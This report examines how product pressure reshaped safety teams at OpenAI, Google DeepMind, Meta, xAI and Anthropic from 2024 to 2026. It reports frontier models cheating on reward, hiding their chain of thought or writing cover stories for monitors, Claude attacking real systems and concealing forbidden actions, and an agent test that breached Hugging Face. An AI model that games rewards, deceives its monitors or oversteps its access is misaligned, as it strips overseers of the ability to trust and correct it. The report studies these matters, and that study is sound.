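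The firings are weak evidence of product pressure. None of the three complained in the letter about a launch date. Balesni came closest when he wrote on X that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its "near-term interests", but that is his inference about the company's motive. The work that he and Korbak were doing has a more specific connection to product pressure. If a new design makes a model more capable but harder to monitor, a company that refuses to use it gives an advantage to any competitor that uses it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to have agreed with the three about the technical danger. He had publicly called monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", and they quoted him with approval.

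A similar dispute occurred in 2024, when OpenAI fired two other researchers with ties to its safety work, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, The Decoder reported. Two episodes in about two and a half years could mean that OpenAI punishes safety researchers who talk to outsiders, or that safety researchers break confidentiality rules more often because they are more likely than most staff to think outsiders ought to know something. OpenAI has not published how many employees in other jobs it fired for the same offense, which would help show which explanation is right.

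### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson had resigned from OpenAI by October 3, when The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). There is no reported connection between his resignation and the firings that week.

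Robinson criticized OpenAI's "iterative deployment", which he called trial and error. Brundage had already objected to the burden of proof it puts on anyone who wants to wait, but Robinson's objection is more basic. In passages reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that trial and error, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable". If both claims are true, a company that keeps using the method while its models improve will eventually have a failure too large to learn from.

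The first claim is close to true by definition, since a company that finds some of its problems by letting them happen will have some problems. The argument depends on the second claim, which has less evidence behind it. The Hugging Face breach was certainly more serious than a chatbot's bad recipe advice. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay, reports that Robinson also said OpenAI's strengthened safeguards soon failed again. A monitor raised an alarm, but two and a half hours passed before someone stopped the training run by hand.

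But the number of known incidents can also rise because a company is looking harder. OpenAI said it was reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, as Bot Mutiny noted. A search that large will turn up things nobody would have noticed a year earlier. This doesn't refute Robinson, whose claim is about how bad the failures are rather than how many there are, but it is a reason to be careful with the long list of incidents that critics cited that autumn.

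The attack on Hugging Face is also a problem for OpenAI's side, regardless of trends. Iterative deployment is meant to keep early mistakes small through gradual release, but the models involved were still in a test, and gradual release can't limit the harm from an unreleased model. A company also can't rely on tests to keep mistakes small if the tests themselves can harm outsiders.

Robinson wanted laboratories to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy and slow planning that one person's mistake does not become a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making airplanes or reactors safe. This is one person's recollection of a large company, but he oversaw a dozen launch reports and would probably have met such people if they had been important to launches. He also called the industry's measures of how well models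 match human values "coarse". 华尔街见闻 reported that he argued companies should develop a science of making models behave safely when unobserved before building much stronger ones.

"As the company sprints from one launch to the next", he wrote, it was failing to take the care he thought necessary. He considered whether he should have stayed to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but he and his colleagues had been "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". He did not blame his colleagues. In a passage that Bloomberg quoted in *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he wrote that they were smart, worked hard and tried to make good choices.

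This complaint differs from the one about GPT-4o in 2024, when testers said a launch date had shortened the time for a particular set of tests. Robinson described staff who might well finish the tests for every launch and still have no time to ask whether they were the right tests. Such pressure leaves little evidence because no manager overrules a finding and no deadline cuts a test short, so a report on any one launch could look sound.

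Robinson must have joined around the spring of 2023, before OpenAI announced the Preparedness team. He therefore worked there while Preparedness was a separate team, while several groups shared its tasks, and after the 2026 merger. If the sprint was much the same throughout, how the teams were organized mattered less than the schedule. However, Robinson led transparency work and may have known more about the reports at the end of the process than about the testing.

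OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He listed changes the company was making: better security in its research and testing environments, training models to do tasks responsibly, more work with outside evaluators, and monitoring that would catch worrying behavior earlier. Pusateri answered Robinson's criticism by saying that OpenAI will give up speed when necessary, and the cancellation of a model that autumn supports his claim. The improvements are a weaker answer, because many of them repair weaknesses that the summer's incident had exposed, which is the approach Robinson was criticizing.

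He concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the company. This follows from his account of the sprint, though it is an odd conclusion for an essay about culture, since outsiders can't give a company a culture. If the people who see the problem are too busy to fix it, and their managers are competing with other laboratories, someone else has to reduce the disadvantage of slowing down.

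### Doubts about releasing the strongest models

By late November, the debate had shifted from how quickly to release new models to whether to release them at all. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. They said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others thought the companies should stop training new models.

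Mills gave two technical reasons for the worry. Companies train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and a more capable model is better at earning the reward by cheating. Researchers had relied on reading a model's chain of thought to catch such cheating, but sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Korbak and Balesni had worked on this subject until OpenAI fired them.

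Researchers and other employees also said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. These fears concerned a decision the companies had not yet made. They are evidence about trust inside the laboratories, which matters because staff who don't trust their managers may stop bringing them bad news. They don't show that OpenAI had released a model against its testers' advice.

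OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. The spokesperson also said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," which applies equally to OpenAI. Some people at both companies favored reserving future frontier models for internal use. That would relieve product pressure in one sense, because there would be no launch date. But any assessment that a company carries out only before release would never happen, even though the company would be using the model every day, quite possibly to build the next one.

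By then, OpenAI's leaders were expressing some of the same concern in public. Altman said Pachocki's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development was the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. The Next Web reported that on November 30 Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. These statements make it harder to believe that the executives don't see the danger. But an agreement would slow competitors too, so an executive can sincerely want one and still feel unable to slow down alone.

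### How far to trust the testimony

Many of the sources for these reports are anonymous. A reader can't tell whether any given one of Axios's two dozen sources trains models or sells them, how many of them work at OpenAI, or whether some had already spoken to Wired or the Financial Times. The three reports may therefore rest on fewer independent sources than they appear to. OpenAI had just fired three people over confidential information, so sources there had an ordinary reason to stay anonymous, and their anonymity is not a sign of bad faith.

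People who resign and write essays are also a poor sample of a workforce, since contented employees rarely approach magazines. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, for example, left Preparedness to work on healthcare without complaint. Testimony from people who stayed or joined is the best correction for this bias. Korbak and colleagues mentioned that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, far more than have publicly resigned from the company over safety.

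In September Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the board of its foundation and the Safety and Security Committee. 华尔街见闻 reported that on joining he wrote of a significant risk that rapidly accelerating AI would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. Robinson cited him in the essay. Christiano has no grievance as a former employee that would explain the warning, and he had just accepted a share of the responsibility for preventing such a loss of control. But his warning is about the danger from AI and does not confirm what Robinson wrote about the sprint.

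Former employees who still hold OpenAI shares lose money if their criticism lowers the share price, especially with a stock market listing in preparation, so their criticism deserves somewhat more weight than their praise. The writer gwern argued that, as of July 2025, OpenAI could still forbid former staff from selling their vested shares. That would give anyone who knew about it a reason to stay quiet, even without a clause against criticism. Robinson and the three researchers may or may not hold shares.

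Someone who has joined a rival, by contrast, gains if customers think the old employer is careless. This is less of a worry with Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before quitting and accusing the companies of "gambling with our lives". A career motive also explains little when the person could easily have found other work. Lawfare found it implausible that the leaders of Superalignment had exaggerated the danger in 2024 to stay relevant, partly because Sutskever and Leike were talented engineers whose skills went well beyond safety. Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm and wrote that the decision to speak out was his alone. Hiring the firm shows that he wanted people to read the essay, which is a reason to check his claims but hardly a reason to reject them.

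The exit agreements that penalized criticism until May 2024 also distort comparisons over time. Silence from people who left before then is poor evidence that they were happy. Some of the increase in public criticism since then must come from people being freer to speak, so a rise in critical essays from 2023 to 2026 doesn't show that safety at the company got worse at the same rate.

The testimony is most persuasive where people in different jobs and years independently describe the same pressure. Leike, who ran exploratory research, wrote in 2024 that he could not get enough computing power. That autumn, sources told Fortune (2024) that relentless pressure to introduce GPT-4o and later o1 was straining the safety teams' ability to keep up. Outside testers complained in 2025 of having only days to test models. Robinson, who oversaw launch reports, wrote in 2026 of having no time to think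 beyond the next one. These people have surely read one another's complaints, and a shared story can spread through a profession. But they complained of different shortages, and people merely repeating a story would tend to repeat its details.

The Hugging Face breach greatly weakened one response to the warnings about launch pressure, which was that nothing very bad had happened. That response was still reasonable in 2024, when Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* expressed sympathy for people who warn of problems that haven't occurred yet, but observed that the harms from language models had so far been more funny than terrifying. The breach did not show that the warnings were right, since the cause of the missed signals is still unclear.

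OpenAI's own admissions are the most credible evidence, because a company has no reason to invent them. Together, the staff accounts and Chen's memo make it very likely that the pace of launches strained safety work at OpenAI. They give much less support to the accusation that executives knowingly accepted a serious danger to ship a product. None of that autumn's named witnesses described such a decision.

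## Reorganizations at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Anthropic, 2024 to 2026

Other frontier laboratories have also moved, shrunk or redirected their safety teams, but their insiders have said much less about it than OpenAI's. Most public information about Google's changes comes from the company's announcements, and most about xAI's comes from former employees. This uneven evidence makes the companies hard to rank, but it shows fairly well what each of them changed. At Meta and xAI, it also shows that the pursuit of speed or growth conflicted with safety review.

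### Google: safety researchers follow the models

Google DeepMind formed an organization called AI Safety and Alignment in February 2024. WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024) reported that it combined existing safety teams and was to expand into the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Anca Dragan, who had worked at the self-driving car company Waymo, led it while still running an AI safety laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. Sumability's *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group to Address Harms* noted that the organization's concerns ranged from bad medical advice to AGI, and that it had a new team for AGI alongside an older one called Scalable Alignment.

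Google had a commercial reason to create the new organization. Gemini would describe the plays of a Super Bowl that had not happened yet, and it would write disinformation about the Titan submersible with convincing but false citations. A news article reprinted by cur.at presented the organization as Google's response to policymakers angered by such output, at a time when the company had just cut thousands of jobs. Product pressure usually pulls people away from safety work, but an embarrassing product can also lead a company to invest in it. This motive explains Google's interest in false answers, which customers can see, better than it explains the AGI team.

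That April, Google also moved the Responsible AI teams in Google Research to Google DeepMind. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in *Building for our AI future* that the move was "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had recently moved other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety group, where it was spending more on testing. Reuters' *Google consolidates its DeepMind and Research teams amid AI push* (2024) described the Responsible AI teams as working on safe AI development.

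The move gave the researchers a new reporting line and divided the responsibility work between two organizations. OpenAI's Mark Chen gave much the same reason more than two years later, when he merged safety into research. But Google's researchers had little choice about moving, because in the same note Pichai put all of the company's large-scale model building into DeepMind and left Google Research with other subjects, such as algorithms and quantum computing. If the Responsible AI teams had stayed, they would have been studying models that a different division built.

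Google may have kept more of its testing independent of the model builders than OpenAI did, because it left some of that testing in a central group. Pichai did not say whom Trust and Safety reported to or whether it could stop a launch. He said Google was standardizing its launch requirements for AI features.

Pichai wanted the whole restructuring to "improve velocity and execution", which sounds like product pressure. But his stated aim for the responsibility teams was to make products accurate and trustworthy and to clarify who was accountable for what. No one from those teams has publicly described losing time, staff or influence in the move, so there is too little evidence to show that product pressure drove it.

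A year later, despite the clearer accountability, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Fortune reported in April 2025 that this apparently broke promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google published the report weeks later, and an AI governance expert called it "meager". Google may have finished its tests on schedule and only written them up late, but outsiders could not check that at launch.

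### DeepMind's publication rules and its later changes

That spring DeepMind's scientists also described new obstacles to publishing. The Financial Times spoke to seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quoted the story as saying that "strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published. One current researcher said they could not imagine DeepMind now releasing "the transformer papers", the Google research behind today's language models.

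Besides keeping inventions from competitors, DeepMind had held back work that showed weaker performance by Google's own models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, researchers said, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Keeping inventions secret is ordinary commercial practice, and someone worried about a race to AGI might even welcome it. An unflattering test result gives competitors nothing to copy, but customers and regulators could learn from it. Simple self-interest doesn't easily explain holding back the work on OpenAI's models, since Google would gain from a rival's embarrassment. DeepMind may have feared retaliation in kind, or wanted to give OpenAI time to fix the flaws.

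These rules are the best evidence of product pressure on DeepMind's research, though they were not a reorganization in the usual sense because nobody changed teams or managers. OpenAI's economists complained of something similar later that year. The rules are weaker evidence about safety research, because nobody has reported how many of the delayed papers were about risks.

DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, one of its safety teams, then changed its own mandate. In the December post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith (2025), Neel Nanda and six other researchers explained the change as a matter of strategy. The team had given up its focus on ambitious reverse-engineering of models. It would now choose problems that stood directly in the way of AGI going well, prefer those it was unusually well placed to solve, and check its progress with experiments.

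The Financial Times reported on July 29, 2026, that DeepMind had disbanded the team behind AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. The work had won a Nobel Prize for Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and his colleague John Jumper. The newspaper presented the change as part of an overhaul of DeepMind's research strategy. There is no known report of a similar breakup in the company's safety organization, but the AlphaFold case suggests that even an exceptional record might not protect a safety team from being disbanded.

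### Meta: product teams take over risk review

Meta's most important change affected the people who review new features in its apps for risks to privacy, children and public debate. Their work was a form of release assessment, although they mostly judged products rather than the dangerous abilities of models. Reporters saw the internal documents, so the account of this case depends less than most on the memories of unhappy staff.

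Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, reported in May 2025 for NPR, the American public radio network, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve a change before it could reach users. Under the new procedure, a product team fills out a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then verifies itself that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, including ones with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default, and the product team decides whether to request a review.

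Meta's reviewers therefore lost the power to hold up a launch, a power OpenAI never gave its Preparedness team. None of the four forms of reorganization quite describes this change. Meta removed the reviewers' influence by giving their decision to the people they used to check, which did not require giving the reviewers a new manager or subject.

Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that it still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and that it was auditing the system's decisions. But according to documents that Allyn and Bond saw, Meta was also considering automating decisions about AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Meta's headquarters in Ireland would still oversee decisions about products and data in the European Union, so users there would keep some protection.

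There is a good argument for some of this, since a reviewer who spends most of the week approving trivial changes has less attention for dangerous ones. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, said that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI because people can only do so much in the time they have. She added that people still need to check the systems.

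The questionnaire is the weak point because an engineer won't mention a risk they haven't thought of. The AI system can then approve an incomplete description even if it assesses the answers correctly. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers were not privacy experts and that their employer judged them mainly on other things, including how quickly they launched products. He said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". An audit could catch such failures, but only if the auditors examine the product as well as the questionnaire.

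Product pressure is easier to show at Meta than at Google. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, wrote to staff in March 2025 that the company was "empowering product teams" and simplifying decisions. People inside Meta saw the change as a win for developers who wanted to release features faster. Meta denied that the change would cause harm, but did not deny wanting to streamline decisions. The NPR report gives no example of a harmful feature that the new process let through.

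### Meta's two cuts of October 2025

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in both AI research and risk review within days, and the two are easy to confuse.

The larger cut, which had little to do with safety, came on October 22, when Meta told about 600 people in its AI unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, that it was eliminating their jobs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). The unit had nearly 3,000 employees and had become overly bureaucratic, according to an internal memo reported in Fox Business' *Meta cuts 600 jobs amid AI expansion push*. Alexandr Wang, the unit's leader, wrote that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". He spared TBD Lab, a new group that included many of Meta's expensive recent hires.

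FAIR, Meta's long-standing fundamental research group, was one of the teams that lost staff. It had often competed with product-oriented teams for computing power, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Cuts 600 Jobs in AI Division to Streamline Operations*. OpenAI's Superalignment team had similar trouble getting computing power, but FAIR worked on AI in general. Nothing in these reports suggests that Meta singled out safety researchers.

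The smaller cut followed directly from the automation plan. Meta let go of more than 100 people in its risk organization, most of whom reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which cited the New York Times. GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* lists product risk program managers and a shared services team among the affected roles. Protti told staff that technology could now handle many routine decisions, so "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did". Meta spokesperson Thomas Richards confirmed the cuts, according to Briefly's *Meta told some employees their jobs are being replaced by tech*.

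Protti also said that the change would free his teams for the most complex problems. That could be true even with fewer people. Suppose 100 reviewers handle 1,000 projects a month, and the company automates 900 of the reviews and dismisses half the reviewers. Each remaining reviewer then has two projects a month instead of ten. But they would be working on the most complex problems only if the 100 hardest projects reached them, and under Meta's procedure that depends largely on the product teams. Protti did not say how many roles he was cutting, and Meta has not published how many reviewers remain.

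### xAI: a very small safety team gets smaller

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, had few safety staff to reorganize. For most of 2025, two or three people made up the team responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, according to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation from February 2026. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people in similar jobs. Herald Business relayed a different count from The Information, which put the team at about six in late 2025 and fewer after that. Both counts may be right, since one covers most of the year and the other its end, or they may include different jobs.

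The Post's sources said xAI was trying hard to win users. After Musk returned to xAI from his US government job in May 2025, he promoted a new metric, "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking with Grok. xAI had earlier advised several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing training data so that the chatbot wouldn't learn to produce it, but it had changed this practice by that summer. It also released a sexualized companion called Ani, with written instructions to be extremely jealous and to expect users' "UNDIVIDED ADORATION".

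Safety staff at X, the social network that Musk also owns, repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. By this account, they also had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. Critics of OpenAI's decision to split up Preparedness worried about a similar problem, that no one would be clearly responsible for a risk.

In early December 2025, three senior xAI employees who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behavior announced that they were leaving. The same month, xAI added its image-editing tools to X, where anyone with an account could use them. The nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok then produced 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission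 opened investigations. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors and that Grok refused to produce anything illegal.

The December departures probably did not cause this, because the rules had changed months before. One person who worked with the image generator had often seen requests to "undress" someone since the spring, and estimated that it complied with about 90% of them. The departures may still have made it harder to stop the launch on X. The company gained users from the worst failure of its safeguards, as Grok's daily downloads were 72% higher in the first weeks of January than in the same period of December.

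More leaders left in February. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Jimmy Ba, a cofounder who led research and safety, thanked Musk in his farewell. Ba gave no sign of a dispute over safety, so his exit is little evidence of why the others left. By then half of the company's twelve founders had gone.

Days later, *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026) quoted a former employee as saying, "Safety is a dead org at xAI". He said that the company had let the safety team go and that its models got little review beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse images. A second former employee said there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a form of censorship. This person also said that engineers released changes immediately, and for a long time without human review.

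These accounts mostly agree with each other and with the Post's, but they differ on some details. Field's first source attributed Grok's turn to sexual content partly to the loss of the safety team, but the Post dated that turn to the spring and summer of 2025, when a small team still existed. The Information's count also suggests that a few safety staff remained afterwards. Field noted that a new organization chart from Musk did not mention a safety team, though the chart showed only four areas, all of them products, and might leave out much of the company's other work.

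Musk responded to the criticism by saying "Everyone's job is safety", according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026). The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reported that he had described the wider restructuring as a way to "improve speed of execution". Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's detailed questions.

The reply takes embedding to its extreme, but a company with hardly any safety specialists has almost nobody to embed. When an engineer releases a change without review, the only person who has checked it is the one who made it, working under the same deadline and with the same blind spots. After the scandal, xAI advertised dedicated safety jobs and tried to recruit more people for its AI safety team, which suggests it also saw the need for specialists.

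In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in a California court. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he alleged that he had repeatedly complained that xAI was neglecting safety while developing Grok, and that it fired him in September 2025, before a planned safety presentation to its leaders. He mainly worried that Grok might incite discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction, according to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026). The companies had not commented at the time. Kim now runs an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

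Kim's complaint gives only one side, but it is specific enough to check, since a planned presentation to executives usually leaves an invitation or slides, which a court can order a company to produce. The complaint also concerns a different kind of danger from the image scandal. Several people and documents support the claim that xAI loosened its rules on sexual content to attract users, but the claim that it neglected catastrophic risks depends mostly on the size of its safety team and on Kim's account.

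Herald Business also relayed a claim by two former employees that more than half of Grok's traffic involved sexual or other adult material. If so, stricter safeguards would have threatened much of the product's use. That would be a far more direct conflict between safety and business than any documented at the other three companies.

xAI's owner has since cut a product team as well. In November 2026 SpaceX's AI group laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. Job losses at a company that reorganizes this often are poor evidence of hostility to safety unless something else, such as an ignored warning, supports that reading.

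### Anthropic: a resignation and a new institute

Anthropic presents itself as a company founded on safety, so reporters paid close attention when Mrinank Sharma, the head of its safeguards research, resigned in February 2026. *Why I Left Anthropic* reprints his farewell letter to colleagues, which contains the sentence "The world is in peril." Several writers put that phrase in a headline, including Hawley (2026) in *A 'World in Peril'*.

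The next sentence of the letter is about "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI is only one. Sharma's criticism of his employer is much milder. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself, in society at large and in the organization, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

He did not say what the pressures were, and he did not accuse Anthropic of releasing a model too early or anyone of overruling him. He wrote that he had achieved what he wanted there, including developing defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism that the company had deployed. He praised Anthropic's "willingness to make difficult decisions and stand for what is good". He planned to write and perhaps to take a degree in poetry.

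In a footnote to the letter, Sharma said he had written about the pressures in more detail in two internal documents, one of them on strengthening the company's safety mission through "internal transparency and accountability". He said he would like to share both but couldn't because of confidentiality agreements. The footnote makes the letter harder to dismiss as a general reflection on the times. The document's title suggests that he thought Anthropic's accountability needed strengthening, though a careful employee might write such a paper at any company. Anthropic could resolve much of the uncertainty by releasing the documents. Without them, the letter is evidence that a senior safety researcher felt some pressure, but it doesn't show that the pressure came from products.

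Sharma's departure is not known to have led to any reorganization. Anthropic made a larger structural change early that year, for other stated reasons, when it announced the Anthropic Institute under cofounder Jack Clark, who became Head of Public Benefit. The institute combined the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models, with the Societal Impacts and Economic Research teams, and began with around 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. It was also starting work on forecasting AI progress and on how powerful AI will interact with the legal system.

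Much of this is readiness work, which OpenAI's AGI Readiness team did until October 2024. Anthropic wants the Institute both to tell the world what the company is learning and to influence how the company acts. OpenAI's chief futurist had only the first duty. At the same time, Anthropic announced a larger Public Policy team under a separate leader, Sarah Heck. The separation matters because a company can more easily publish unwelcome findings if its researchers don't report to the person who lobbies for it. An economist at OpenAI had complained of becoming part of an advocacy arm.

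The separation has limits, because Clark is a cofounder and executive and the Institute depends on Anthropic for money and data. Anthropic also says that the Societal Impacts team turns its findings into changes to Claude's behavior, new tests and product improvements. The company hired Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, partly to connect its economic research with model training. Anthropic did not say whom the three teams had reported to before, so it is hard to tell how much their independence changed. Nobody has shown that product pressure played a part. The Institute's willingness to publish something that hurts Claude's sales would be a better test of its independence than its place on the organization chart.

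Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was also about AI safety. His post announcing it had more than 115 million views by the time he spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). He told Axios that he had quit two months before his equity would have vested, so he had no Anthropic shares to protect. But his warning was about the technology and the companies building it, and he is not known to have described a change to a safety team.

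On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was turning toward safety work with a payoff within 18 months, a change that had already been under way for a year. The team had recently spent much of its effort investigating why Claude had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. It was also concerned about Claude Mythos 5.2, which was much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team gave these as its reasons for the change. DeepMind's interpretability researchers had made a similar decision a year earlier, so one company's launch schedule is unlikely to explain both. Still, many of the urgent problems came from models that Anthropic had already built, so the pace of development influenced the team's agenda even if no executive dictated it.

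### The four forms compared

| Change | Form | Evidence of product pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Google moves its Responsible AI teams, 2024 | New reporting line; work divided between two organizations | Pichai wanted a faster company, but no staff account links this to the safety teams |
| DeepMind's interpretability team, 2025 | Change of mandate by the team itself | None known |
| Meta automates risk review, 2025 | None of the four; product teams take over the decision | Strong, from internal documents and memos |
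| xAI's safety staff leave, 2025 to 2026 | Closest to a leader's exit followed by dispersal | Strong for sexual content, thinner for catastrophic risks |
| Anthropic Institute, 2026 | New reporting line for three teams | None known |
| Anthropic's interpretability team, 2026 | Change of mandate by the team itself | None known |

The form of a reorganization is a poor guide to the reason for it. Google and Anthropic both changed whom some teams report to. Google moved researchers closer to the people who build models, as OpenAI did with its safety teams in July 2026, while Anthropic put its stress-testers under an executive whose job is to inform the public.

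The strongest evidence of product pressure comes from Meta and xAI, the two cases that fit the four forms least well. Meta could weaken its reviewers by changing a procedure, before it dismissed any of them. xAI never built a safety team as large as its rivals' teams, so it had little to disband. A count of closed teams would therefore miss the most important change at Meta and make xAI look better than OpenAI, which had far more safety staff to reorganize.

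## What happens to exploratory research inside product-aligned teams

A product-aligned team takes its priorities and deadlines from a product or an upcoming model release. Researchers who move into one may keep their subject, their titles and most of their colleagues, but exploratory research can still dwindle because every launch gives managers a sensible reason to postpone it. The move can also bring researchers better models, more computing power and people ready to use their findings. No laboratory publishes enough to show which effect is larger, so the evidence comes from studies of other industries, interviews and counts of papers.

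### How launches change the work

A researcher moved to a product-aligned team might want to study whether models that behave well in tests behave differently when nothing suggests they are being tested. She might expect the project to take 18 months, while her new team would release a model every three months.

Deadlines work against an exploratory project before it begins. At the quarterly planning meeting, a researcher's proposal competes with a repair for a fault that customers have already reported. The repair will be ready for the launch and her results won't, so her manager chooses the repair, and may well be right to. Three months later there is another fault, and the manager makes the same choice. Nobody ever rejects the research, but after a while she proposes something that fits into three months, such as measuring a behavior that everyone already knows about.

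If a researcher does start an exploratory project, launches interrupt it. In the weeks before a release, the team wants everyone who understands the model to help finish it. A month away can delay her project by more than a month, because she has to work out where she left off. If the team has moved to a new model in the meantime, she may have to repeat her experiments on it.

A manager also has to judge the researcher's work. A small improvement to the next model shows up in a test score, while a year spent establishing that a promising method fails looks like a year without a result, even if it saves other people from trying the same thing. Even a manager who isn't hostile to research may therefore give the better review to the colleague who improved the score.

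Suppose she finishes anyway, and finds that the company's training makes the behavior worse. She is now reporting a problem with her manager's model, not another group's as she would be in a separate team, and the people who approve the paper may have to answer for what it says. Companies can restrict publication without moving researchers into product teams, as Google DeepMind's approval rules and the complaints of OpenAI's economists showed, but embedding adds a more personal reason to hold a paper back or never write it.

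In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), the organization theorist James March explained why such small choices add up. He distinguished exploring new possibilities from exploiting what an organization already knows how to do. The benefits of exploration come later, are less certain, and often go to a different part of the organization from the one that funded it. Exploitation brings quick, clear feedback, and each success makes the organization better at it. That raises the reward for doing more of it and makes the alternatives look worse. March thought this kind of learning was likely to be "effective in the short run but self-destructive in the long run".

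### Interviews with AI ethics staff

The best first-hand account of these pressures predates most of the reorganizations at frontier laboratories. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The smallest of these companies had about 6,000 employees, so they would not have included OpenAI or Anthropic, which were smaller at the time.

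Few of those interviewed met open opposition. Product teams were mostly friendly and said they wanted to help, but product managers controlled the time and money. One former ethics worker, identified as Sam, recalled the usual answer as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Another said that no vice president would speak up for a team that was delaying somebody's product.

Performance measures caused a different problem. "James", a doctoral student, interned at a company that earned its money from user engagement. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong during his internship. The engineers did not have to prove that the feature was safe, so when the evidence was inconclusive, the feature stayed as it was.

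James also had three bosses in three months, and he could not find out what earlier teams had tried so that he could avoid repeating it. Ali and colleagues concluded that frequent reorganizations especially harmed ethics staff, because people without formal authority need to know whom to ask and to have that person's trust. A researcher with a long project is in a similar position, because a new manager has no reason to feel bound by the previous manager's promise of another year for the project.

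The interviews also contain some of the best evidence for embedding. Staff had good experiences when product teams consulted them during design, and bad ones when the teams came to them after training the model. Separation could leave them with nobody to advise. "Siva", a director at a large company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because his own people reviewed their launches, although academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

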